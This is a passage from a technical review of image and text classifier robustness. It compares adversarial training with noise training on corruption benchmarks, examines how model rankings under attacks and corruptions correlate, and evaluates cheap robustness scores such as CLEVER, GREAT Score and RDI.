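Both methods raise overall average accuracy by almost five points, but they greatly lower accuracy on some corruptions. Adversarial training cut accuracy under the most severe contrast reduction from 85.7% to 55.3%. Noise training cut it to 19.4%, not far above the 10% expected from random guessing. Laugros and colleagues saw the same pattern in their adversarially trained networks, which gained accuracy on noise and blur but lost it on contrast.

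The half-space argument doesn't apply to fog or contrast loss, because neither changes an image in a random direction. Random noise is almost certain to run nearly parallel to the boundary. Contrast loss moves every pixel toward the same grey. The direction of that change depends on the image, so it may lead straight toward an error.

A common explanation for the losses is based on spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. The low frequencies contain gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and the high frequencies contain fine texture and sharp edges. The argument has four steps:

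1. In photographs, most of the variation is at low frequencies, and the high frequencies are weak.
2. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency. It therefore drowns out the fine detail first and leaves the broad shapes recognisable.
3. A network trained on noisy images learns to ignore fine detail and rely on the low frequencies. Adversarial training has a similar effect, because a small budget is enough to overwhelm a weak signal.
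4. Such a network copes better with damage to fine detail, such as noise, pixelation and compression. It copes worse with fog, which covers the picture with a smooth haze, and with contrast loss, which mostly shrinks the low frequencies because that's where most of the variation was.

This explains the largest gains and losses in the table, but not every result. Blur removes fine detail, so it should hardly affect a network that doesn't rely on fine detail. But in Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, noise training lowered accuracy on four of the five kinds of blur. Their ImageNet results fit the explanation better, since noise training helped with all three kinds of blur they could test without extra compression. A change in brightness has the lowest frequency, but it lowered the noise-trained network's accuracy by only about two points.

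Contrast loss may also reduce accuracy for a simpler reason. Both methods train a network to ignore small differences between pixels, and severe contrast loss makes every difference small, so the network may ignore the object as well. This would explain why training with even heavier noise reduced accuracy under mild contrast loss too. At the second of the five severities, accuracy was 94.2% with ordinary training, 77.1% with noise of up to σ = 0.1 and 50.7% with noise of up to σ = 0.4.

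Training on noise can fail even on slightly different noise. In Ford and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, it raised accuracy on images with freshly generated Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the published ImageNet-C files, which are compressed. At the highest severity, the noise-trained network was 57% accurate on the fresh images and 10% accurate on the compressed ones, although people can hardly see the difference.

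### Smaller budgets and a mixture of noise levels

Some of these losses come from training with changes that are too large or always the same size. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion noted in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) that earlier studies had reused networks built to resist attacks, without adjusting the budget. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with several l∞ budgets and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. Average accuracy on the corrupted images was 74.5% with ordinary training, 82.7% with a budget of 1/255 and 73.8% with the usual 8/255.

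The larger budget reduces accuracy on clean images, and accuracy on damaged images falls with it. The network that best resists attacks is therefore not the best at handling everyday damage. Ford and colleagues did find a benefit at 8/255, but they tested a larger network with different training settings.

An l2 budget worked slightly better still, at 83.4%. The best value was only 0.1, although the changes in CIFAR-10-C are typically more than ten times as large. In the half-space model, such a small budget can help against random noise because moving a flat boundary 0.1 further away lets the noise's l2 norm grow by about 2.4 at the same 1% error rate. Kireev and colleagues suspect that something similar happens with other kinds of damage, but they don't prove it. In their comparison, adversarial training, noise training and a penalty on large gradients all reduced accuracy under fog and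 contrast loss.

They also found that noise training can overfit to a single noise level. They trained a network with noise of σ = 0.05 on every image, then measured its loss at levels between 0 and 0.1. The loss was lowest just below σ = 0.05 and higher on both sides, so the network did worse with less noise. In high dimensions, nearly all noise vectors at σ = 0.05 have a length close to 2.8, and training on them doesn't control what the network does at shorter distances. Adversarial training targets the worst point anywhere within the budget, and its loss showed no such dip.

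Leaving half of the images in each training batch clean largely solved the problem:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, damaged | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Noise on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
| Noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial, l2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

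On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, training with noise added to every image slightly reduced accuracy on damaged images. Adding noise to half of the training images raised that accuracy by almost eight points, while adversarial training raised it by less than one point.

Noise training has an advantage in this comparison because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 kinds of damage in the test. Kireev and colleagues also chose each budget and noise level based on accuracy on damaged images, and someone who didn't know what damage to expect couldn't tune a network so well.

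Overfitting to one noise level may have hurt the noise-trained network in *PRBench* too. Uniform noise of up to 8/255 nearly always has a length close to 1.0, and the network's accuracy fell quickly in stronger noise. Training with Gaussian noise at the same nominal radius raised the score in uniform noise of up to 0.12 from 70.5% to 85.3%. The Gaussian noise was probably stronger, since the ordinary network also did worse in it. So at least part of adversarial training's lead in the benchmark comes from the weak noise used in the competing method.

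Adversarial training protects against random noise more reliably than training on noise protects against attacks, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. Training on noise protects against attacks only when they are small compared with the standard deviation of the training noise. Both methods usually help with pixelation and compression, and adversarial training with a small perturbation budget also helps with blur. Neither protects against fog or contrast loss, and both often reduce accuracy on images with these corruptions.

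### When a misleading clue stops working

A classifier can also fail on an undamaged photograph if it learned to rely on the wrong part of the picture. In the training images of Waterbirds, a bird image dataset, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. A network can classify most of these correctly by using the background, but it will then misclassify a duck in a forest. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) examined whether adversarial perturbations make a network rely more or less on such clues.

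Their mathematical model has two features, the bird and the background. The bird always matches the label, while the background matches it in a share ζ of the training images. The values of each feature form two Gaussian clusters, and m₁ and m₂ measure how well separated the clusters are for the bird and the background. If a linear classifier gives the background a relative weight τ, its accuracy is

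Φ( (m₁ ± τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) )

with a plus sign for images whose background matches the label and a minus sign for the others. Suppose that m₁ = m₂ = 4. A classifier that ignores the background (τ = 0) is 97.7% accurate on both groups. With τ = 0.5, its accuracy is 99.6% when the background matches and 81.4% when it doesn't.

Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes after every training step, so Wang and colleagues used a two-stage version instead. They trained one classifier on clean data, perturbed the data once to mislead that classifier, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. They tested the second classifier on data in which the background matched the label only half the time.

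With an l∞ budget, the attack shifts every value by the same amount ε, however informative that value was. An invented example with one number per feature and ε = 0.2 shows the consequences. The signal here is the average amount by which a feature points to the right class:

| Case | Bird signal | Background signal | Background ÷ bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally clear features, ζ = 70% | 1.0 → 0.8 | 0.4 → 0.2 | 0.40 → 0.25 |
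| Equally clear features, ζ = 95% | 1.0 → 0.8 | 0.9 → 0.7 | 0.90 → 0.88 |
| Bird clearer, ζ = 95% | 2.0 → 1.8 | 0.9 → 0.7 | 0.45 → 0.39 |
| Background clearer, ζ = 95% | 1.0 → 0.8 | 1.8 → 1.6 | 1.80 → 2.00 |

When the background is only a moderately good clue to the label, the attack removes a larger share of the background's signal, and the second classifier gains less by using it. When the background almost always matches the label, the result depends on which feature is easier to recognise. The last row shows the harmful case, in which the second classifier gains even more from using the background than before.

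Wang and colleagues prove results of this kind for linear classifiers. Training with l∞ perturbations improves accuracy on the balanced test for moderately biased data over a wide range of m₁ and m₂, and for highly biased data when the bird is the easier feature. Earlier theory found that adversarial training with l1 or l2 perturbations makes a classifier rely more on misleading clues, so the choice of norm matters here too.

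They confirmed the pattern on artificial Gaussian data, including with standard adversarial training, which generates a new attack at every step. This supports the two-stage simplification well, but photographs don't have neatly separate features for bird and background. To predict whether adversarial training will help on a real dataset, an engineer would have to know which misleading clues the dataset contains and how easily a network can learn them.

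## Do the two rank models alike as models and data grow?

Adversarial training can make a network more robust to both attacks and noise, but the models that do best in noise may not be the ones that best resist attacks. The two scores can rise together across many models without either causing the other, because both may depend on clean accuracy, model size or training data. They can also be unrelated across models, even though one training method improves both, if the models differ in other ways that affect the scores more.

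### How to compare two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the models' ranking by one score matches their ranking by the other. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Clean accuracy alone can make the two rankings agree, because a network that gets few clean images right will usually get few altered ones right too. Dividing accuracy on altered images by clean accuracy, as in Laugros and colleagues' robustness score, reduces this effect but can favour weak models. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), the model that kept the largest share of its clean performance, both on corrupted images and under attack, had weaker clean performance on most datasets. Another model, ZACH-ViT, had the best average rank on clean images, corrupted images and single-step attacks.

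A partial correlation removes the part of the agreement that clean accuracy accounts for. If C is the corruption score, A the attack score, X clean accuracy and r the correlation between two of them, it is

[r(C,A) − r(C,X) · r(A,X)] / √[(1 − r(C,X)²)(1 − r(A,X)²)]

Suppose both scores correlate at 0.7 with clean accuracy and at 0.49 with each other. Their partial correlation, controlling for clean accuracy, is then zero, so clean accuracy explains all their apparent agreement.

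### What RobustART found in 2021

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, compared 49 well-known architectures on ImageNet, plus about 1,200 that an automatic search had produced. They used the same training techniques for all 49, apart from the optimiser, so that differences in training would not obscure differences between architectures. Besides attacks and natural corruptions, they tested "system noise", the small changes that occur when software decodes or resizes an image differently. These were the top five in four of the tests:

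| Rank | Clean images | AutoAttack (l∞) | ImageNet-C | System noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ResNeXt-101 | ViTAE-S | ResNeXt-101 | EfficientNet-B4 |
| 2 | WideResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 | WideResNet-101 | DenseNet-201 |
| 3 | RegNetX-6400M | DeiT-B | ResNet-152 | ResNeXt-50 |
| 4 | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-101 | ResNeXt-101 |
| 5 | Swin-B | ViTAE-T | RepVGG-B3 | ResNet-152 |

No model is in the top five for both AutoAttack and ImageNet-C. The AutoAttack leaders are all transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The ImageNet-C leaders are all convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the whole image. Three of these networks are also among the five most accurate models on clean images, so the ImageNet-C ranking probably depends heavily on clean accuracy.

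Clean accuracy can't explain every difference, though. WideResNet-101 and RepVGG-B3 have almost the same size and clean accuracy, and both are in the top five on ImageNet-C. Under PGD with a budget of 0.5/255, WideResNet-101 scored 36.6% and RepVGG-B3 scored 23.7%.

The two rankings agreed better within a family of architectures. In most families, including the ResNets, larger models were more robust to attacks, corruptions and system noise. Some small, fast networks were exceptions. Larger EfficientNets were also less robust to l∞ attacks, though more robust to l1 and l2 attacks. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because larger EfficientNets take larger images, on which the same l∞ budget allows a larger total change.

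The models' ranking also depended on the attack budget. DeiT, a transformer, beat the convolutional ResNeXt under PGD at a budget of 0.5/255 but lost to it at 2/255. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) likewise found that correlations between robust accuracy and other benchmark scores sometimes changed significantly with the budget.

### What later comparisons changed

The convolutional networks' lead on ImageNet-C came at least partly from the training recipe. When Tang and colleagues replaced the shared recipe with one designed for transformers, the clean accuracy of the transformer ViT-B/16 rose from 66.7% to 75.1%. Its ImageNet-C score (100% minus the mean corruption error) rose from 30.0% to 41.5%, about the same as the 41.4% of ResNet-50, a much smaller network. But the new recipe made ViT-B/16 less robust to adversarial attacks, and its score against the strongest of several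 small-budget attacks fell from 22.3% to 18.7%.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared newer convolutional networks with transformers of nearly the same size. Both groups averaged 81% clean accuracy. The transformers kept 69% of their accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 62% for the convolutional networks, and also had a higher average score under attack.

Hesse and colleagues compared 326 public ImageNet models. The attack score combined accuracy under FGSM and PGD at 8/255, and the corruption score was accuracy on ImageNet-C, both divided by clean accuracy. The rank correlation between the two scores was about 0.01, effectively zero. Liu and colleagues had earlier found a positive correlation with fewer models. When Hesse and colleagues used a similar set, they got 0.65, so the correlation depends heavily on which models are compared.

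The correlation was positive among transformers and negative among convolutional networks. Averages for matched groups of models show how different choices affect each score:

| Change | FGSM and PGD score | AutoAttack score | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks: more training data | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| Transformers: more training data | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.09 → 0.05 | 0.69 → 0.75 |
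| Adversarial training | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.04 → 0.68 | 0.66 → 0.62 |
| Pretraining without labels, then fine-tuning | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.07 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| A long training recipe called A1 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.05 | 0.50 → 0.06 |

The A1 row is a reason to doubt the overall correlation. A1 training appears to quadruple adversarial robustness, but almost all of the gain disappears under AutoAttack, probably because it came from gradient masking. The A1 networks also do surprisingly badly on ImageNet-C, classifying about 5% of images correctly despite 80% clean accuracy. The collection includes up to 57 models trained with A1 or one of two shorter versions. Many are ResNets trained on the standard ImageNet images, which may be why the negative correlation appeared only among convolutional networks trained on those images.

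Hesse and colleagues repeated the analysis with AutoAttack, and all the statistically significant conclusions stayed the same. But nearly all models without adversarial training scored below 0.1 on AutoAttack, so their scores differ too little to rank them well. A correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence that the two properties are unrelated. Comparing median distances to the nearest error, or scores at a very small perturbation budget, would be a better test.

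The effect of more training data on transformers is more convincing because it appears in both studies and with different attacks. The extra data came from ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images, compared with 1.2 million in the standard set. Tang and colleagues found that pretraining on it raised ViT-B/16's ImageNet-C score from 29.9% to 50.2% but lowered its robustness to the strongest of their attacks. Someone choosing between these transformers by ImageNet-C score would tend to pick the ones that are easier to attack.

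### From a million images to 22 billion

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, studied a much wider range of training data. Their 36 models had 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and were trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Some were trained on labelled images, some on images alone and some on images with captions.

They measured the share of correctly classified images that each model got wrong after one of six kinds of change:

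- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- a semi-transparent pattern of circles over the image, at four strengths
- semi-transparent polygons, in seven versions
- the object cut out and placed on a black or patterned background
- ImageNet-C corruptions at five severities
- ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sketches and other renditions of the same classes

Zimmerli and colleagues call all six "attacks", but none involves searching for a change that fools a particular model. The changes are random or fixed in advance, and most are far too large to count as adversarial perturbations in the usual sense. Despite its title, the study therefore measures robustness to several kinds of image damage and altered content. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

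The average failure rate over the six kinds fell steadily with scale:

failure rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀(training images)

failure rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 log₁₀(parameters)

Models trained on ten times as much data fail about three percentage points less often, and models with ten times as many parameters fail 13 points less often. But larger models usually train on more data, and the correlation between the two was 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the effect of ten times as much data shrank to 0.46 points, while the effect of ten times as many parameters was still 12.53 points. By this formula, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images without enlarging the model would lower the failure rate by only two points.

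The kind of data and training also mattered. The largest DINOv2 model, which was trained without labels on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest average failure rate, 10.3%. Two large models trained on about 155 times as much data had slightly higher rates.

Zimmerli and colleagues published the results for each model, so it is possible to check whether ImageNet-C puts the models in the same order as the other tests. The rank correlations below are this report's own calculation from their 36 models:

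| Test compared with ImageNet-C | Rank correlation | With clean accuracy held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Polygons | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Circles | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Random colour changes | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| New backgrounds | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.24 | 0.62 |

A model's rank on ImageNet-C predicts its rank on masked images well, and clean accuracy explains only a small part of the agreement. Model size explains even less, since the correlation for the circles is about 0.83 with the number of parameters held fixed. For ImageNet-R, holding clean accuracy fixed increases the agreement, because models trained on captioned web images are very good with drawings and paintings but many of them have low clean accuracy. These figures are rough because there are only 36 models, many from the same few families.

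Even where overall agreement is high, two models can swap ranks as a distortion gets stronger. Two CLIP models, which learn from captioned images, had the same architecture but different training data. With faint circles, the first failed on 15.0% of images and the second on 18.8%, and the first was also slightly better on ImageNet-C. But with the strongest circles, the first failed on 87.7% and the second on 77.3%.

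Mask scores are also easy to improve by training on masks. On a ten-class test with strong polygons, an ordinary ResNet-50 was 26% accurate, while one trained on similar but fainter polygons was 87% accurate. Six people averaged 93%. So a high score may show only that a model was trained on similar images, as the LAION-C paper argued about ImageNet-C.

This study is good evidence that larger models handle many kinds of fixed damage better, but it gives no information about the distance to the nearest error.

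### What noise means for text

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Noise in text means random typing errors, swapped or missing words, or randomly inserted tokens. Adding a small Gaussian number to a token makes no sense, because there is no valid token between "cat" and "car".

The half-space formula therefore has no direct counterpart for text, because it needs a noise level σ and straight-line distances, and text changes in discrete steps. The number of changed tokens is one possible distance, but it is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Deleting the single word "not" can reverse the right answer, whereas a tiny change to an image's pixels almost never changes its correct label.

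The number of possible changes is also finite. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token sentence has about a million versions that differ in one token, and an evaluator with enough time could test them all. But an attacker who adds ten tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possibilities, which is too many to test, so they need a search method.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, defines separate measures for small variations and for attacks. For a model that makes a yes-or-no or similar decision, R_class is the expected probability that the decision stays the same when the input changes slightly. V is its vulnerability to a given family of attacks. For a model that writes text, a third measure, R_stab, compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each next token before and after a small change. Maloyan proves that, for attacks that stay close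 to the original input,

V ≤ 1 − R_class

This would be convenient, because a test with small variations would then give a bound on the damage from attacks. However, if R_class is an average over random variations, the inequality can't hold for every attack. Suppose that, for every input, one variation in a thousand changes the decision. R_class is then 99.9%, but an attacker who can find that variation succeeds every time. The bound is therefore useful only for attacks that satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and a search for the worst variation may not satisfy them.

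### Text classifiers of different sizes

The best measurements across model sizes are of the resources needed to make a text classifier robust. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed data that Howe and colleagues published on classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models, in eight sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Canale registered the method and the decision rule before looking at the results, which reduces the risk of choosing an analysis because it gives a striking answer.

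Howe and colleagues had trained the classifiers in rounds against GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for harmful tokens. Canale measured how much computation this took before GCG succeeded on at most 10% of test inputs, including the cost of finding the adversarial examples. Clean accuracy had to stay within two points of its starting value. On the main task, spam detection, the cost grew as

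cost ∝ N^0.60

where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large thus needed about four times as much computation, but only about 38% as many training examples. As a share of the computation for pretraining, the cost fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

The exponents for the other three tasks were 0.35 for film reviews, 0.40 for checking whether two passwords match and 0.49 for comparing word lengths. The word-length exponent is too uncertain to pass Canale's test for growth slower than model size.

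Differences in the training schedules weaken the result. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, and the attacks grew stronger more gradually for the small models. This probably inflated the small models' costs and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared one schedule, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to settle the question.

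Some classifiers were instead trained against RandomToken, a weaker attack that tries random tokens. None, at any size, reached the 10% target against GCG on any task. The lowest success rates for GCG were between 15% and 35%. This resembles the result for images, where training on random noise gives little protection against a strong attack.

Canale's reanalysis doesn't compare the two rankings because it has no score for typing errors or other random changes. It is therefore still unknown whether the text classifiers that best tolerate such changes also best resist GCG.

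### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take both images and text as input. The simpler ones match a picture to the closest of several descriptions. Hesse and colleagues compared 24 of these with ordinary classifiers that use the same kind of image network. The vision-language models had slightly lower ImageNet-C scores (0.60 compared with 0.62) and much lower AutoAttack scores (0.01 compared with 0.09). They did far better on sketches and other unusual styles of picture, so good results on such pictures don't indicate resistance to attacks.

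Newer models can answer questions about a picture. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 of them on 133 versions of image damage. They measured the loss of accuracy as a share of the benefit from seeing the image:

relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − accuracy on damaged images) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without any image)

This correction is useful because a model can answer some questions from the text alone. Size helped in some families, but it didn't determine the ranking. On MMBench, a test of visual understanding, the average error for Qwen3-VL models was 3.9% with 4 billion parameters, 5.2% with 8 billion and 3.5% with 30 billion. In another family, InternVL3.5, it fell steadily from 7.7% to 6.0% as the models grew from 4 to 14 billion parameters.

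The ranking also depended on the questions. The largest Qwen model had the lowest error of nine models on MMBench but the third highest, 12.1%, on MMMU-Pro, a harder test of reasoning. The smallest Qwen model had an error of −6.8% on MMMU-Pro, so damaging the images seemed to improve its answers. This improvement is probably mostly chance, because the test had only 532 questions and seeing the images raised the model's accuracy by only seven points.

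Saxena and colleagues did not test attacks. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of both attacks and everyday corruptions, but for models with image networks designed to resist attacks. Two such networks, produced by a method called AdvXL, made the models more robust to corruptions than earlier robust networks did. This suggests that robustness to attacks and to corruptions can improve together among models with adversarial training, but not that ordinary models would rank the same way on both.

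A proper comparison would test several sizes of ordinary vision-language models on the same questions, under fresh noise at a known σ and under a strong attack. The attack budget would have to be small enough that the models don't all score close to zero.

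## Can a cheaper score replace the attack search?

AutoAttack is slow on large models, so several researchers have proposed scores that are meant to give the same answer without an attack. A score can replace the attack only if it passes three tests:

- it ranks models in the same order as strong attacks do
- gradient masking doesn't fool it
- it takes much less computing time

AutoAttack's ranking of models varies with the attack budget and the sample of images, so a substitute score can't be expected to match it perfectly. In *GREAT Score*, Li, Chen and Ho (2023) compared AutoAttack's rankings of CIFAR-10 models at l2 budgets of 0.3 and 0.7 and found a rank correlation of 0.95. On ImageNet, rankings based on 10,000 random images had an average correlation of 0.91 with the ranking based on all 50,000. A substitute with a rank correlation of 0.9 would therefore match AutoAttack's ranking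 about as well as AutoAttack does when run with a different budget or sample.

### Error in noise

Ford and colleagues tried the noise test on published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken. These defences included reducing the number of brightness levels, compressing the picture, smoothing it, resizing it at random, replacing random pixels with their neighbours, and removing noise with a trained network. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. This check would have taken minutes and given the defences' inventors good reason to doubt their results.

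The half-space model explains why failing this check is informative. Suppose the noise has σ = 0.1 and the nearest error is 0.1 away, so the network gets 16% of noisy copies wrong. A defence that moved the error to a distance of 0.3 would cut this rate to 0.13%. Such a large drop is easy to see, so if it doesn't appear, the boundary probably hasn't moved.

Passing the noise test is much less informative. An attacker with an l2 budget of 0.5 can still reach an error at distance 0.3, so robust accuracy may not have changed. To move the error beyond 0.5, the defence would have to bring the error rate under noise below about one in 3.5 million. A test with 10,000 noisy images can't distinguish that rate from one in 100,000, which would leave an error at 0.43, still within the budget. The noise-trained ResNet-18 in *PRBench* would have passed, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was zero.

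A defence can also fail this check and still resist attacks. The adversarially trained MNIST network resists small l∞ attacks, but it would have failed because its boundary is far from flat. A bad result in noise is therefore a reason to investigate a defence further, and the attack is still needed even when the result is good.

### CLEVER

CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimates a distance from an input within which no error exists. This is like estimating how far you are from the sea. If you stand 100 metres above sea level and the ground is nowhere steeper than 1 in 2, the shore must be at least 200 metres away.

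For a classifier, the height is the lead g, the score of the predicted class minus the score of some wrong class. The steepness L is the largest gradient of this lead anywhere within a distance R of the image. No change smaller than both g/L and R can make the wrong class win.

This would be a proof if we knew L, but finding the steepest point is another worst-case search. CLEVER instead extrapolates from random samples, much as engineers estimate the highest possible flood from yearly records:

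1. Draw 1,024 random points within R of the image, compute the gradient of the lead at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to them. Its formula is F(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y below a, so it has an upper limit, a. Extreme value theory predicts this kind of distribution for the maxima of many independent draws from a bounded quantity.
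4. Use the fitted limit a in place of L. The score is the smaller of g/a and R.

This gives a score for one wrong class. For an attack that may end in any wrong class, CLEVER repeats the calculation for every wrong class and takes the smallest score.

A true lower bound cannot exceed the distance at which an attack has already found an error. CLEVER's score exceeded that distance for up to 4% of the images on two ImageNet networks, and for 15% to 25% on a third, Inception-v3, under the strongest l2 attack. Weng and colleagues found that the excess was usually small.

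The rankings are a bigger problem. These are the average l2 results when the attack aimed at a random wrong class:

| Network | Distance the attack needed | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 |

CLEVER ranks the three networks in the reverse of their order by attack distance. The attack distances are close together, so their order could be partly chance, but CLEVER rates Inception-v3 as over 50% more robust than ResNet-50. The two measures did rank four small CIFAR-10 networks in the same order.

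CLEVER also takes a lot of computation. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 repetitions are usually enough, but even 50 require 51,200 gradients per image for a single wrong class. The gradient attacks in AutoAttack take at most 1,900 steps per image. On ResNet-50, 50 repetitions for one wrong class took about 250 seconds, so covering all 999 wrong ImageNet classes would take almost three days per image.

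Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that masking inflates CLEVER's estimate of robustness, just as it inflates estimates from attacks. His example puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary network, rounding every pixel value up to the next of 255 steps. The rounding hardly changes the picture, so the network remains easy to fool. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every gradient CLEVER samples is zero and the score is as high as possible.

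CLEVER is meant only for functions with bounded slope, and a staircase has vertical jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a very short, steep ramp. This bounds the slope, but the random points CLEVER samples almost never land on a ramp. He added that rounding inside the computer can cause the same failure by accident. Someone who gets a good CLEVER score can't tell from it whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

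Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that their score is meant for designers who know how their network processes an image. A designer can leave the staircase out when computing gradients, as Athalye and colleagues did in their attacks. With this correction, masking didn't raise the score of a 121-layer ImageNet network. Against the most likely wrong class, the network's average score was 0.142 without a defence, 0.102 with eight brightness levels per colour and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

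The reply works for masking that the evaluator knows about. But anyone who knows which step to leave out can make the same correction in PGD, so CLEVER has no advantage over an attack here. Weng and colleagues also point out that CLEVER uses the network's raw scores, which avoids the accidental masking that occurs when probabilities round to zero or one. That is one common cause, but Goodfellow's objection still holds for causes that nobody has noticed.

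In the same paper, they derived a second version that accounts for curvature. If s is the slope at the image and h is the largest curvature nearby, no error exists within a distance of (√(s² + 2hg) − s)/h. They estimated h by sampling too. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the average scores from both versions were about a seventh to a quarter of the distance at which an attack found errors.

### GREAT Score

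GREAT Score is far cheaper because it uses only the network's confidence. For an image whose right class gets probability p and whose most likely wrong class gets probability q, the score is

√(π/2) × (p − q), or 0 if the network is wrong

The constant is about 1.25, so an image scores 0.63 if the right class gets 70% and its closest rival 20%. Li and colleagues average this score over 500 pictures from an image generator, and they specify the class of each picture so that they know the right answer. They use generated pictures because a fixed test set may not represent all the images a model could be given. Generated pictures also let an outside auditor test a model without needing anyone's private photographs.

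They present the average as a certified lower bound on the mean l2 distance to the nearest error. By their own account, the guarantee covers only l2 changes and the kind of pictures the generator produces. It also can't hold for every classifier. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by a large constant pushes its confidence toward 100%, so every correctly classified image scores about 1.25, but it doesn't change which inputs the network misclassifies. An attack on one of Weng and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 networks found errors at an average distance of 0.195, far below 1.25.

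The formula does give a valid guarantee for a different classifier, one that averages its confidence over copies of the image with added Gaussian noise of σ = 1. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise this strong would hide most pictures. Li and colleagues checked their claim on 20 generated images with one robust network. Every score was below the distance at which an attack succeeded, but the test is too narrow to establish the general claim.

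Their second theorem gives the number of pictures needed to estimate the average to a given accuracy. With 500 pictures, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the average is within 0.80 of its true value, a margin larger than the whole range of scores for the CIFAR-10 models, 0.11 to 0.58. This guarantee is very conservative. The actual standard error is at most 0.03, but that is still larger than some of the gaps between models with neighbouring scores.

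On 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, GREAT Score's rank correlation with the leaderboard was 0.66. The model with the highest GREAT Score was seventh on the leaderboard. When Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the same generated pictures that GREAT Score uses, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.37.

A calibrated version of the score reached a correlation of 0.90 with the leaderboard. To calibrate it, Li and colleagues attacked every generated picture and adjusted how the networks' raw scores are converted to confidences until the ranking matched the attack distances as closely as possible. The calibrated score therefore depends on the attack it is supposed to replace. They calibrated and tested it on the same 17 models, so the correlation may be lower on new ones. The uncalibrated score had a correlation of 0.8 on ImageNet, but that means little with only five models.

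Li and colleagues left out all models with zero robust accuracy, which is a serious omission. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are often at least 95% confident, while robust ones are only 60% to 70% confident on images they classify correctly. With these probabilities, the formula gives an ordinary network at least 1.13 on a typical correctly classified image and a robust one at most 0.88, so the easiest network to attack would rank first.

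GREAT Score ran about 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack, and it works on services that reveal only their confidence. Li and colleagues used it on six online services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. All six scored lower on generated faces with glasses than on those without. To check this result, Li and colleagues attacked one of the services, and its accuracy fell to 65.8% on faces with glasses and 89.0% on faces without. GREAT Score may therefore be more useful for comparing groups of images within one model, where the confidence scale stays the same, than for comparing models.

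### RDI and the Auto-ART screen

*RDI* (2025) introduced the Robustness Difference Index, which requires neither attacks nor altered images. It measures how neatly a network separates the classes in its features, the numbers it computes before the final class scores. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, included a version of it in a toolkit that screens models before attacking them. The calculation has three steps:

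1. Average the features of all images in each class to find the centre of the class.
2. Compute the average distance between centres, B, and the average distance from an image to the centre of its own class, W.
3. The score is (B − W)/B, or zero if this is negative.

If the centres are 10 apart and a typical image is 3 from its own centre, RDI is 0.7. A high RDI means the classes are compact and far apart. RDI doesn't measure how far the features move when the pixels change slightly, which robustness also depends on. Two networks could arrange the clean images identically, and so have the same RDI, even if the same small change to an image moves the features ten times as far in one network as in the other.

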